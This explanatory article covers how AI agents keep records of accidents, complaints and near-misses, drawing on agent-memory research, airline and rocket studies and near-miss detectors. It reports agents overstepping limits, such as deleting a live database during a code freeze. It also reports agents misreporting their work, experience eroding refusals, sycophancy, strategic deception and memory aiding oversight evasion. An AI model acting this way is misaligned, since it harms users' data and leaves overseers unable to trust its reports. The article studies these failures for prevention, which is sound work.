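# AI agents' memory of past harms and near-misses as a way to prevent repeated accidents

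## How an AI agent carries experience from one task to the next

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. Unlike a chatbot, it can cause damage directly, for example by deleting files. Agent memory of past harms means keeping records of such accidents, user complaints and errors that nearly caused damage, and using them to change what the agent does later. Airlines and hospitals collect incident reports for the same purpose. Developers have to build this memory deliberately, because an agent normally starts each task with no information about the previous one.

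### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop of observing, choosing an action and seeing the result. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. The software runs the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the same loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Anthropic calls the software around the model the "harness"; it supplies the tools, applies the permissions and loads any stored memory.

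A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally do not change after release, so what the model learns about the current job comes from the text it is given, called the context. Codex resends the whole conversation with every request, so the context grows with each step until it approaches a maximum length. The software then replaces older text with a summary. This is called compaction, and it can drop early instructions.

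An agent begins each session with an empty context, apart from whatever the harness loads into it, so it has no record of an accident in an earlier session unless something outside the weights carries it over. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, start from the problem that agents repeat errors when they approach each task in isolation. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, wrote that most AI models had little ability to store and later retrieve a record of what they do. His description fits today's products less well than those of early 2025, because OpenAI and Anthropic now ship memory features with their coding agents.

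### Harms, complaints and near-misses

Such a memory might hold the kinds of events in this invented example. A user asks an agent to check before deleting anything. Later, the agent tries to delete a shared folder, but a read-only permission stops it. A week after that, the user tells the agent to free disk space. The agent deletes a folder that it thinks is a build cache, a set of temporary files that software tools can regenerate. The folder is actually a link to another location in the file system, which holds customers' uploads. The backup restores all but six hours of files.

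The user's request is a complaint in the broad sense of an objection to what the agent does or how it works. Nobody has lost anything yet, but a complaint need not involve damage. It matters because it gives information about what the user wants that the agent could not get from the files.

The blocked deletion is a near-miss, an event that could easily have caused harm but did not. Safety specialists commonly ask whether a slight change in circumstances would have led to damage, and here a different permission setting would have been enough. The agent's own judgment did nothing to prevent the harm. In the agent's context, the near-miss appears as one line of output reporting a refused operation, much like the routine errors a coding agent runs into all day.

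The loss of six hours of uploads is a harm rather than a near-miss because it did actual damage to the user or to other people, even though the backup reduced that damage. Not every undo feature would have helped. Claude Code takes a snapshot of files before the model edits them, but according to Anthropic, restoring a snapshot skips files behind symbolic links and cannot reverse actions on remote systems such as databases.

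### Event records and lessons

An event record is a stored account of what the agent did, in what situation and with what result. For the lost uploads, it would contain the instruction to free disk space, the command, the path, what the agent checked beforehand, and the later discovery of the link and the gap in the backup. A lesson is a rule or warning that a person or the agent infers from one or more event records, such as "Before deleting a directory, find out whether it is a link and where it leads."

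The same record supports other lessons. "Never delete this path" would prevent only an exact repeat. "Never delete anything without approval" would have saved the uploads, but it would also interrupt the agent when it clears real build caches. Each interruption would be a false alarm, meaning a warning or block on an action that was safe and wanted. Whoever writes the lesson has to guess which future situations will resemble the old one, and keeping the record lets a later reader make a better guess.

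Psychologists make a similar distinction in human memory. DeChant explains that episodic memory concerns particular past events a person took part in, semantic memory concerns facts, and procedural memory concerns how to do something. Event records are most like episodic memory, and most lessons are semantic or procedural. One of DeChant's safety proposals is that agents should not be able to edit their own memories. This rule would protect event records as evidence, but it suits lessons badly because they need rewriting when they turn out too broad or too narrow. A person could do that rewriting instead of the agent.

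Course slides from UT Austin on memory for coding agents distinguish a temporary handoff, which records the current status and next action of unfinished work, from durable memory. Most of what happens in a task belongs in neither, and the slides advise students to add to durable memory only the lesson that should change future work. A sample entry from August 2026 describes a software build that failed because of how it wrote file paths. The entry notes that the obvious repair brings the bug back and identifies this as the part worth recording, because the next programmer or agent would probably try that repair first.

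### Where experience can be kept

There are five places to keep experience. They differ in what is left when the session ends.

| Place | What it might hold after the lost uploads | What survives the session |
|---|---|---|
| Current context | Every command and its output | Nothing in the model's view, though a transcript may stay on disk |
| Notes or rules file | A line about checking links before deletion | The file, which the harness loads at the next start |
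| Searchable store of past runs | The run itself, or lessons drawn from it | The whole store, of which the model sees only what a search selects |
| Rule in the surrounding software | A block on deletions outside the build directory | The rule, in force whatever the model decides |
| Later retraining | Training examples in which the agent checks the link first | No effect until the developer trains the model again, then a change in the weights |

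The context holds the most detail for the shortest time. Claude Code also writes each message, tool call and result to a file on the user's machine. Resuming the old session restores that history, but a new session does not load it. The software deletes old transcripts after a set period, as Anthropic's documentation on memory explains. A complete event record of the lost uploads could therefore stay on the disk for weeks without affecting any later action before the software deletes it.

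Notes files are the simplest way to carry lessons from one task to the next. Claude Code loads instructions that people write in CLAUDE.md or its cross-vendor equivalent, AGENTS.md, along with notes that the model writes for itself from the user's corrections. Anthropic advises users to add an instruction when the model makes the same mistake a second time. That threshold is reasonable for formatting mistakes, but after an agent deletes customer data, the instruction should be added the first time. Some instructions load only when the model opens files that match a pattern. A condition for showing a lesson or running a check is called a trigger.

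The notes that the model writes for itself have tighter limits. At the start of a session, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of their index, whichever comes first, and the model has to decide to open the more detailed files. The notes also stay on one machine, so a colleague's agent on another gets no warning from them.

OpenAI's *Memories* describes a comparable feature in Codex, which turns earlier conversations into local files that can include "known pitfalls" and supporting evidence, so some of both the record and the lesson is kept. The feature is off by default and processes a conversation only after it has been idle for some time, so a session that starts soon after an accident may run without the lesson. OpenAI tells users to keep rules that must always apply in AGENTS.md or in project documentation. This makes the text more likely to reach the model but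 doesn't ensure that the model acts on it. Anthropic acknowledges this limit, describing its instruction files and notes as "context, not enforced configuration".

A searchable store can hold far more than fits into a context, but it requires an additional step, retrieval, in which software selects stored records or lessons and places them in the context. If the search misses the right item, the agent acts without it.

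A lesson built into the surrounding software becomes a hard check, which is a permission, block or required approval that applies whatever the model decides. The read-only permission in the invented example was a hard check, although nobody had set it up in response to an accident. A guard is also outside the acting model. It is a separate program or model that judges a proposed action before it runs.

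Retraining is the slowest way to carry experience forward, and most users cannot do it. *Re-ReST* (2024), a research design, trains a second model to improve on an agent's attempts, then trains the agent on its own runs together with the improved ones. The retrained agent does not have to search for past lessons or fit them into its context. But Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) note in *ExpeL* that training takes a lot of computing and can weaken the model's general abilities, and that the companies behind the leading models do not release the weights. A firm that rents a commercial model and loses six hours of uploads can change the agent's notes, memory store and permissions the same day, but any change to the model's weights is mostly up to the developer.

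### Designs in which agents write their own lessons

In 2023 researchers began to publish work on agents that write down what they learn from failure. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an actor attempts a task and an evaluator scores the attempt. After a failure, a third model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which goes into the context for the next try. The agent eventually completed 130 of 134 simulated household tasks, such as finding a spatula and moving it. In a separate test on questions about Wikipedia articles, the reflection added 8 percentage points compared with simply showing the model its most recent attempt. This is early evidence that a lesson can help more than the record of the attempt it came from.

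Reflexion, however, used its reflections to retry the same task. It usually kept one to three of them, and in the household tests the researchers reset the environment after each failure. A company's server can't be reset to the moment before the uploads disappeared, so any benefit from remembering the loss has to come in a different task, perhaps months later.

ExpeL, by Zhao and colleagues, lets an agent carry lessons from one task to the next. The agent first practices on a set of training tasks, using Reflexion to retry the ones it fails, and stores every run. A model then compares failed and successful runs of the same task, and looks for patterns across successes in different tasks. It uses these comparisons to maintain a list of general insights by adding, editing, upvoting or downvoting entries. Each new insight starts with a score of two, and the system removes it when the score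 reaches zero. On a new task, the agent gets one attempt. It sees the full list of insights and the most similar successful runs, but no records of failed runs.

These two designs are no longer current, but their basic method is still in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) uses Reflexion with a memory that holds three reflections and drops the oldest to make room for a new one. A fourth failure therefore removes the lesson from the first, however serious the first failure was.

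ReasoningBank is a later design for agents that handle a stream of tasks. After each task, a model judges whether the run succeeded, without access to a correct answer. A model then distills the run into items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the content of the lesson. Items from failed runs describe pitfalls to avoid. For the next task, the system retrieves the items from the most similar past tasks. On WebArena, a test of agents on website tasks, one Gemini model completed 40.5% of tasks without memory, 42.1% with a store of raw past runs and 48.8% with ReasoningBank. Ouyang and colleagues also found gains with two other models. The designs it was compared with mostly learn from successes, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the gain comes from distilling the runs and how much from including the failures.

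Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, put the lessons into a long, itemized playbook in the context. In their system, ACE, a Generator attempts tasks, a Reflector extracts lessons from the results, and a Curator turns them into small additions to the playbook. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often it proved helpful or harmful. The additions are small because notes can lose most of their content when a model rewrites them in full at each step. In one run that Zhang and colleagues observed, a single rewrite cut the notes from 18,282 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the model reached with no notes. Such a rewrite could delete a warning about links that no one had judged obsolete. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) also lets the procedure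 for writing the notes evolve, and reports better results than ACE from fewer practice runs.

These gains are in the share of tasks that an agent completes. Accident prevention needs a different measure, the recurrence rate, which is the share of later opportunities for a known error in which the agent repeats it. An agent can complete more tasks overall and still delete files through the next link it encounters. Success scores can also hide an accident. The run that destroyed the uploads did free disk space, so a model judging it by the user's request might well have recorded it as a success.

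## Why keep a record of accidents

An agent that has caused an accident may later face a similar situation, and a lesson from the accident could stop it from repeating the error. This works only if a person or program notices the accident, a person or model finds its cause, the lesson is present in the agent's context or the surrounding software when a similar situation arises, and the agent acts on it.

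Any of these can fail in the invented example. Unless someone connects the cleanup with the missing uploads, nobody will know there was an accident to record. An investigator might blame the loss on a careless delete command and never find out that the folder was a link. A good lesson about links might never reach the agent that clears the next disk. And an agent with the lesson in its context might still skip the check because the folder has a name like an ordinary cache's.

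### The arithmetic of four steps

The share of repeats that a record prevents is the product of four probabilities, each of them conditional on the step before:

prevented = P(noticed) × P(cause found, if noticed) × P(lesson present, if cause found) × P(agent acts, if lesson present)

The values in this table are invented.

| Step | Probability | Share of repeats still preventable |
|---|---|---|
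| Event noticed | 0.8 | 80% |
| Cause found | 0.7 | 56% |
| Lesson present | 0.8 | 45% |
| Agent acts on it | 0.9 | 40% |

The record prevents only about 40% of repeats, even though each step's success rate looks acceptable on its own. If the agent would otherwise have repeated the error at half of its later opportunities, the record lowers the recurrence rate from 50% to about 30%. If all four steps succeeded 90% of the time, the record would prevent about 66% of repeats. To prevent 90%, each step would have to succeed more than 97% of the time.

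Finding the cause is the weakest step, so it has the most room for improvement. Raising the chance of finding it from 70% to 90% would raise the total from 40% to 52%. Making the agent follow every lesson it sees would raise the total only to 45%.

The average also combines errors that get no protection with errors whose repeats are mostly prevented. Noticing the event and finding its cause happen once per accident, while delivering the lesson and acting on it happen at each later opportunity to repeat the error. With these values, 44% of errors never produce a sound lesson, so the agent gets no protection from repeating them. For the other 56%, the lesson prevents 72% of repeats. A company that sees one lesson work well may therefore overestimate how much its record protects it overall.

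### A learner that forgets its disasters

Machine-learning researchers made a related argument before language-model agents existed. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) is about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. It focuses on the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns from batches of stored experience to estimate how much future reward each available action will bring.

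Early in training, the program runs into disasters often and learns to avoid them, so new experience contains fewer and fewer examples. As the network keeps training on this newer experience, its estimates for disastrous situations drift, and eventually the program runs into another disaster. A larger penalty for disasters does not help for long, because it has no effect once the examples have dropped out of storage. Keeping all past experience does not help for long either, because disasters become a vanishing share of it. Lipton and colleagues compared this to a self-driving car that had to hit a few pedestrians periodically to remember to avoid them.

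Their remedy was a second network, the danger model, which they called a "fear model". It estimates the probability that a given state will lead to catastrophe within a set number of moves. After each catastrophe, the software puts the last few states before it into a danger store and the earlier states of that attempt into a safe store. The danger model then trains on equal numbers from both stores, so the rarity of disasters no longer matters. Its output lowers the value that the main network learns to assign to an action:

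target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action available there, F(s′) is the estimated danger, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without the last term, this is the ordinary DQN target.

In one test, a player on a hill earned more reward higher up but fell off if it went too far. The ordinary DQN soon learned to stay safe, but with further training it began always moving uphill. Programs with the danger model stopped falling within 14 attempts. In three Atari games, where losing a life counted as a catastrophe, programs with the danger model scored higher than those without it, but in *Seaquest* they lost lives about as often.

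Experiments by Lipton and colleagues suggest what an accident record should contain. Showing the ordinary DQN its past catastrophes more often brought no improvement. The program needed a signal about the states that come before a disaster, early enough to avoid it. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, some danger models signaled danger only in the last five moves, when the pole was already bound to fall. A warning about links is likewise useless once the delete command has run.

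Caution can also reduce an agent's reward, and Lipton and colleagues derived an upper bound on the loss. If the best strategy enters the danger zone with probability at most ε, and the danger model is accurate, the penalty lowers average reward by at most λε. The bound is small when good strategies rarely need to go near disasters, but an agent that has to delete files every day to do its job has a much larger ε.

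Today's agents don't use intrinsic fear, although researchers still study fear as a signal for reinforcement learning, as in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025). The DQN forgot because its weights kept changing, whereas an accident normally never enters a deployed language model's weights. The idea of a separate store for disasters still applies, because routine entries can crowd a rare accident out of a notes file with a size limit, much as routine experience did in the DQN.

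### Episodes as evidence and as warnings

DeChant argued for giving agents records of their own past, but also gave reasons to worry about such records. He drew on research on human memory and ran no experiments.

Most of the benefits he describes go to the people who oversee the agent. They can't watch everything it does, so they need a record to monitor it. An authority could use the record to verify that a system with both civilian and military uses serves only the agreed ones. Explaining why the agent did something also requires an accurate account of what it did. The agent doesn't need to read the record for any of this, so a company could have good reason to keep one even if stored lessons never changed the agent's behavior.

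DeChant proposes that users add records of undesirable acts, including acts by other agents, to an agent's memory. These would serve as warnings, so that the agent could recognize when it was starting to do something similar. He lists whether and how such examples can prevent similar acts as an open research question, and adds that it may sometimes be better for an agent not to remember an act that its users don't want repeated.

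Records of accidents call for caution because a remembered episode is also an example of how to do something. DeChant imagines a household robot that once saw its owner fetch sugar from the apartment next door. Asked to bake cookies, the robot goes into the neighbor's apartment, because it did not understand that the owner had asked permission first. He also compares recalled episodes to the examples people put in a model's prompt. Researchers have used such examples to override a model's safety training, with more success when they supplied several hundred. An agent's memory could accumulate a harmful set of examples by accident. A detailed record of the deleted uploads, with the exact command and a note that it freed the disk space, might encourage the agent to repeat the deletion.

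Memory could also help an agent evade oversight. To keep up a lie over many steps, an agent needs to track what it has done and what it has told people. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to perform an illegal act in a simulation, deceived strategically about three times as often when it had a text scratchpad. An agent might also use its records to work out when safety audits tend to happen.

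Of the four principles he proposes in response, one is the ban on agents editing their own memories. The other three are:

- People should be able to interpret an agent's memories.
- Users should be able to add and delete memories.
- Memories should be in a format that users can detach from the rest of the system.

DeChant acknowledges some tension between giving users control over an agent's memories and banning the agent from editing them. Accident records add another difficulty, since the user who can delete a memory may be the person whose vague instruction led to the accident. Banning the agent from editing the record would not stop that user from deleting it.

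### When experience weakens caution

DeChant's worry about unpredictable effects now has some experimental support. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that improve themselves from experience. In one experiment, a coding agent worked through a standard set of software repair tasks for three rounds and drew strategies from its attempts. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

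The stored strategies were about fixing software, so the result shows that text with no obvious connection to safety can change how an agent responds to dangerous requests. It does not show that a list of past deletions would make an agent reckless, because the strategies were not accident records. Still, anyone who adds a memory to prevent an accident should test the agent on more than that accident.

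A second experiment used memories closer to event records. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback they received, followed by a new request. None of the models tested acted unsafely without the history, but with it, leading models took the action that had received good feedback before, against the interests of the user or the company, in more than 60% of cases. In one medical case, a user had been shot, and the model offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Because the researchers wrote the histories to lead the models into unsafe actions, these figures are weak evidence of how often an ordinary log would mislead an agent.

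In another simulation, one agent handled 100 rounds of customer service and was tested every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. The logs showed that shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It misread this one event and began to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings.

The agent met three of the four conditions. It noticed the event, kept the lesson available and acted on it, but it got the cause wrong. The arithmetic above counts such a case only as a failure to prevent repeats, but a false lesson can also do damage, and it does more when the agent follows its memory more faithfully. With the invented values, people or software notice 80 of 100 errors and find the cause of 56. Each of the other 24 could produce a false lesson, which would reach the agent in the same way as a good one.

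The remedies Shao and colleagues tried helped only partly. They told the agent that its memories were "for reference only" and that it had to decide independently. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and the success rate of harmful requests fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. In the cases with misleading histories, the average rate of unsafe actions fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. But telling an agent to treat its memories as optional could also weaken memories that prevent accidents, such as the warning about links.

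Shao and colleagues found that models also became less safe when the experience went into their weights through training on their own generated data. Additional safety training raised one such model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may respond differently to both the memories and the remedies.

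### Whether accident records have made organizations safer

Companies and public agencies have kept accident records far longer than software agents have, so it is useful to ask whether failure led them to perform better.

In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) compared how past successes and failures affected the later performance of organizations that launch rockets into orbit. Earlier research had shown that performance improves with experience, but not whether the improvement came from successes or failures. Madsen and Desai found that organizations learned more effectively from failures than from successes, and that knowledge from failures faded more slowly.

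Rocket launches are an unusually favorable setting for learning from failure. *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (University of Colorado Denver, 2010) describes launch failures as high profile and hard to conceal, so the first of the four conditions is nearly always met. Investigators also work hard to find causes. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, a commission went through 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews, according to *Making the Most of Failure* (strategy+business). Users have much less to learn from when an AI agent deletes the wrong folder and reports success.

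Airlines provide more detailed evidence. In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) used reports from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air accidents, on 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 US airlines between 1983 and 1997. An accident involved death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, while an incident was a lesser event that affected or could have affected safety. The researchers measured learning by the number of events per 100,000 departures in later years, controlling for the airline's size, age and profits, the severity of its earlier events and the experience of the whole industry.

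Their main question was whether airlines learn more when past events have varied causes. They sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error and maintenance error, and calculated a diversity score:

diversity = −Σ Pᵢ ln Pᵢ

Pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An event with two mechanical causes and one pilot error scores about 0.64, while an event with one mechanical cause, one pilot error and one maintenance error scores about 1.10. The score is zero when all causes belong to one category.

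Airlines whose recent events had more varied causes had fewer events later. An increase of one standard deviation in the average diversity of causes within each event was associated with about 0.88 fewer events per 100,000 departures, compared with an overall average of about four. The same increase in diversity across an airline's events was associated with about 1.66 fewer. The number of past events mattered much less. Each additional recent event was associated with a reduction of about 0.04, which was no longer statistically significant once the model included diversity across events.

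Haunschild and Sullivan think that varied causes force investigators to look past the person who made the last mistake. An airline executive told them about two accidents within a year, one after a pilot took off without removing ice and the other after a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on the engines. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline saw that its emphasis on leaving on time had rushed both the pilot and the crew. Pilot errors fell as the diversity of causes rose, which fits this explanation. It also fits the explanation that the pilots themselves learned more from varied events, and the researchers could not separate the two.

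Their test of repeated errors is the most relevant to an agent's accident memory. If making an error helped an airline avoid repeating it, more past errors of one kind should have led to fewer of that kind later. The test found this pattern only for events with a single cause, not across all events. Most serious software accidents have several causes. The lost uploads involved a broad instruction, a misleading folder, a missing check and a backup that was six hours old. An agent that learned to inspect links would still be exposed to the other three causes.

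The benefits also varied with the kind of airline. Airlines with few types of aircraft learned from the variety of their own events. The large major carriers did not, but their event rates fell as the industry gained experience. These carriers already had the lowest rate in the data, at 1.18 events per 100,000 departures, compared with 8.78 for medium-sized regional airlines. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that regulators put more pressure on the large carriers, and that these carriers are more likely to have departments that analyze data from other companies.

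The two studies give good evidence that failures can lead to improvement, but weaker evidence that records are the reason. Every airline in the data was under the same national reporting system, so there was no group without records to compare them with. Airlines also changed their aircraft, training and procedures over those years, and the controls can only partly account for these changes. An agent's designer can learn from the airline data that counting accidents is of little use without a broad search for causes.

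### How agents differ from organizations

Organizations often fail to learn from each other's experience. Haunschild and Sullivan recount that investigators of the 2000 Concorde crash learned that British Airways had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995, and that Air France had not made them. An article in The Space Review describes a similar case in rocketry. On the third launch of SpaceX's Falcon 1, leftover thrust pushed the first stage into the second shortly after they separated. About 40 years earlier, Atlas and Thor rockets had run into their own payloads for the same reason.

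Copies of an agent can share lessons more easily than people can. If a company puts the lesson about links into a rules file that all its agents load, every copy has the text from its next session, without a course or bulletin. But two firms may rent the same model and keep separate notes, in which case one firm's agents learn nothing from the other's lost uploads.

According to DeChant, sharing memories makes agents behave more predictably, while keeping them separate can stop dangerous information from spreading. Separate memories can also stop false lessons from spreading. If the customer service agent in Shao and colleagues' simulation had shared its conclusion about refunds, a whole fleet of agents could have started giving money away after one good rating. Lessons spread more slowly through a human organization, which leaves time for someone to object.

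An agent also doesn't risk its career by reporting that it deleted the wrong folder. But the people around it, including the vendor who built it and the employee who gave the instruction, have reputations to protect, and they usually control what goes into the record. Haunschild and Sullivan cite research on organizations whose investigations serve powerful people at the expense of accuracy, and on the habit of blaming the operator. Once a company has fired or transferred that person, it tends to assume that the problem is gone. Companies can make the same mistake with software if they replace a model with a newer version and leave the misleading link and the six-hour backup gap in place.

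An agent may also have an incentive to alter its records. DeChant points out that a system whose reward depends on what it reports from memory might get more reward by changing the memory than by changing its actions. This is his main reason for not letting agents edit their records.

The greatest weakness of copies is that they share blind spots. Haunschild and Sullivan draw on research in which groups with varied information disagree productively and reach better decisions. Even a hundred copies of one model investigating together have the same training and tend to overlook the same things. If one copy didn't consider that a cache folder might be a link, another may miss it when looking for the cause, and a third may miss it when judging whether the lesson is any good. The four probabilities then tend to drop together on the errors that the model is worst at seeing. A reviewer with a different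 background, whether a person or a model from another developer, has a better chance of noticing the link.

Agents can also have far more failures than the organizations in these studies. *51 Years of Space Launches and Failures* counts 419 failed orbital launches worldwide in half a century, alongside 4,517 successes. A company with thousands of agent sessions a day could collect that many errors in a short time. This would make patterns easier to find, but no company could investigate each error as thoroughly as the Columbia commission investigated the shuttle accident. Companies have to decide which events deserve a person's attention, often before anyone knows how much damage those events did.

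## Noticing and recording harms, complaints and near-misses

The first step is to notice that something went wrong. In the invented example, the agent sees that the disk has more free space and reports success, so the user has no reason to suspect a problem until customers ask where their files have gone.

### Signs of harm

Harm usually shows up as lost data, a rollback or an alert from a monitoring system. For example, when a company's uploads folder disappears, its website starts returning errors for files it served that morning, and an employee restores the folder from backup. Either event could open a record automatically. Restores are a particularly good signal because people rarely restore data unless they have lost some.

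A customer who reports a missing photo doesn't know about the command an agent ran hours earlier, so someone still has to connect the two. An investigator can search the agent's logs for the file path and time, if the logs still exist. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists short retention periods among the obstacles to investigating accidents. At the time, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers of OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that the developer would store nothing. The paper suggests keeping logs longer where accidents are more likely or would be more serious, such as when an agent can make purchases from a user's account, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

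Some harms trigger no alert. In *Remediation*, an essay on recovering from agents' mistakes, Vanlightly notes that an agent that only gathers information can produce results that pass every validation check but are badly wrong. The damage comes later, when people or other software act on the results. A person who reviews a sample of finished work can find some of these errors.

### Complaints, including mistaken ones

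Users complain to an agent by correcting it in the conversation, interrupting it while it works or undoing what it did. Software can detect interruptions by logging when the user stops a run, and undone work by comparing the agent's edits with the state of the files an hour later. Neither method requires interpreting language, but to detect a correction, a model has to read the message and distinguish "check with me before you delete anything" from an ordinary next instruction.

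All of these signs can have innocent explanations. A user may stop a run because a meeting has started, or revert a change because a client canceled the order. It is safer to log the interruption with the agent's last few actions, and to call it a complaint only when the user confirms it or a pattern appears. The agent could ask for a reason, but users will stop answering if it asks too often. If a complaint arrives outside the conversation, someone has to match it to the right session. According to Ezell and colleagues, users who send feedback to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which lets the company find the logs.

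Users' complaints can also be wrong. Suppose someone accuses the agent of deleting a report that a colleague had moved. If the agent stores the accusation as a fact, it may become too cautious about folders it is supposed to tidy. Whoever keeps the record should copy the complaint in the user's own words and note separately whether the logs support it.

Two accurate complaints can conflict. One user may want the agent to ask before deleting anything, while a colleague on the same server objects that it keeps asking about temporary files. If the agent keeps only the newer complaint, it loses the protection the first user wanted. The record should include who complained, about which files, and what authority that person has over them. Whoever writes the lesson could then make one rule for temporary files and another for everything else.

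User satisfaction is unreliable evidence too. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that OpenAI suspected a combination of changes, including one intended to make better use of user feedback. An agent's memory could go wrong in a similar way if the agent recorded every objection as an error and every thank-you as a success. Even a valid complaint may not change an agent's behavior. The shopkeeping agent in Anthropic's Project Vend agreed to drop its discounts but soon brought them back.

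### Near-misses

Some near-misses end in a refusal that the harness can log, such as when the operating system denies a permission or the user declines to approve a command. Someone then has to separate a few dangerous attempts from hundreds of harmless errors. A simple filter would flag any refused action that would have changed or deleted something nobody could easily restore. It would flag an attempt to delete a shared folder, but not a failed attempt to read a missing file. It also helps to know why a user declined a command, since people sometimes decline a safe one because they prefer another.

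Other near-misses involve no refusal, because the action went through and nothing bad happened. In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) looked for runs in which an agent skipped a check that company policy required but still reached the right result. In one of their examples, an airline allows customers to cancel within 24 hours of booking, and a customer asks to cancel and says they booked that morning. If the customer is telling the truth, an agent that takes their word for it gets the same result as one that looks up the booking time.

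Their method builds on ToolGuard, an earlier system in which language models turn a written policy into short guard programs for the tools that change data. ToolGuard runs these programs before the agent acts. Rabinovich and colleagues run them afterwards, on the log of a finished conversation:

1. They find each call that changed data, such as canceling a reservation.
2. They run the guard program for that call and see which facts it looks up.
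3. They search the earlier part of the log for the same lookup, or for another one that would have given the agent the same information.
4. If they find none, and the final state of the database is correct, they count a near-miss.

The third step is the most error-prone. An agent can learn that a flight is available from a status lookup or from a search for flights, and the detector has to accept either. To test the detector, one of the researchers labeled about 400 runs by hand. It found every near-miss with search code written by either Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5.1-Codex. It raised no false positives with Claude Sonnet 4's code, but only 35% to 41% of its detections were correct with GPT-5.1-Codex's. A company that adopts the method needs to check its detector by hand before relying on the rates it reports.

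The researchers ran six models on 50 airline tasks, four times each. Near-misses made up between 8.4% (Qwen2.5-72b) and 17.3% (GPT-5-chat) of the runs in which the agent changed data. Qwen's figure is misleading because many of the runs it counts failed outright. Qwen changed data in 144 of 200 runs but finished only about 78 runs correctly. Near-misses made up about 15% of its successful runs.

Agents most often skipped checking that a new flight was available before they moved a passenger to it. Models with more outright policy violations did not have clearly more near-misses, so a company cannot estimate the number of hidden near-misses from the violations it can see. These results come from one benchmark with simulated customers, and developers have since released newer models.

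*PolicyGuide* (2026) applies a similar measure to individual calls. For a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, 25.4% of the successful data-changing calls in correct airline runs lacked a required lookup, as did 47.6% in retail. These rates are not comparable with those of Rabinovich and colleagues, who counted whole runs. Every system scored zero on the telecom tasks, but the paper cautions that its detector was uninformative there, so the zeros may reflect a detector failure.

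Logs can also show whether an agent opened the rules it was supposed to follow. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on healthcare workflows, found that agents opened 29.3% of the required policies on average across 6,750 runs. Successful and failed runs had similar averages, which the paper attributes to the mix of tasks. Agents that broke a policy had often not read it, while those that reasoned badly about clinical questions had more often read the policy and misapplied it. A log of opened files cannot reveal that a policy was misapplied.

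A company needs to look for both refusals and skipped checks. The measure in *PolicyGuide* excludes blocked attempts, so it would miss the agent's attempt to delete the shared folder, while a log of refusals would miss the airline cases. Neither would show that the agent cleared the cache without first looking for a link, unless someone had already written a rule requiring that check.

### Why the agent's own account is not enough

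An agent's report of what it did can be fluent but very wrong, as two accidents in July 2025 showed. A company that stores such a report as the event record may record an accident incorrectly.

*Incident 1178* in the AI Incident Database records that product manager Anuraag Gupta lost files while using Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. In Vanlightly's account, Gupta asked the agent to move his files into a new subfolder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had succeeded and moved the files one by one to a folder that did not exist. According to the database, these moves overwrote all but one of the files. The agent then listed the original folder, found it empty and declared this stage complete.

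The original folder would be empty whether the move had succeeded or every file had been lost. Listing the contents of the new folder would have shown which had happened. If the agent had written the event record at that point, it would have recorded a success. The user discovered the loss and asked the agent to reverse its work, but it could not.

In the Replit case, the agent made the opposite error and overstated the damage. Fortune (2025) reported that Jason Lemkin, a tech entrepreneur, was testing the coding platform's agent when it deleted a live database during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. In a post quoted by the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that the agent had called a rollback impossible and claimed to have destroyed all versions of the database, but the rollback worked when he tried it.

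According to what appears to be Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, rollbacks cover database changes in the development environment. The agent had deleted production data, so the only sure way to find out whether a rollback would help was to try it. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reported that Lemkin could not roll back the changes, although he had already posted that the rollback worked. An accident record based on that article would list a permanent loss.

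When Lemkin questioned the Replit agent afterwards, it also wrote that it had acted because it panicked when its queries returned nothing. A log can confirm the empty results but not the panic. The reasoning text that an agent writes before it acts is better evidence of its motive, although Ezell and colleagues caution that this text does not always match the reasoning behind the action.

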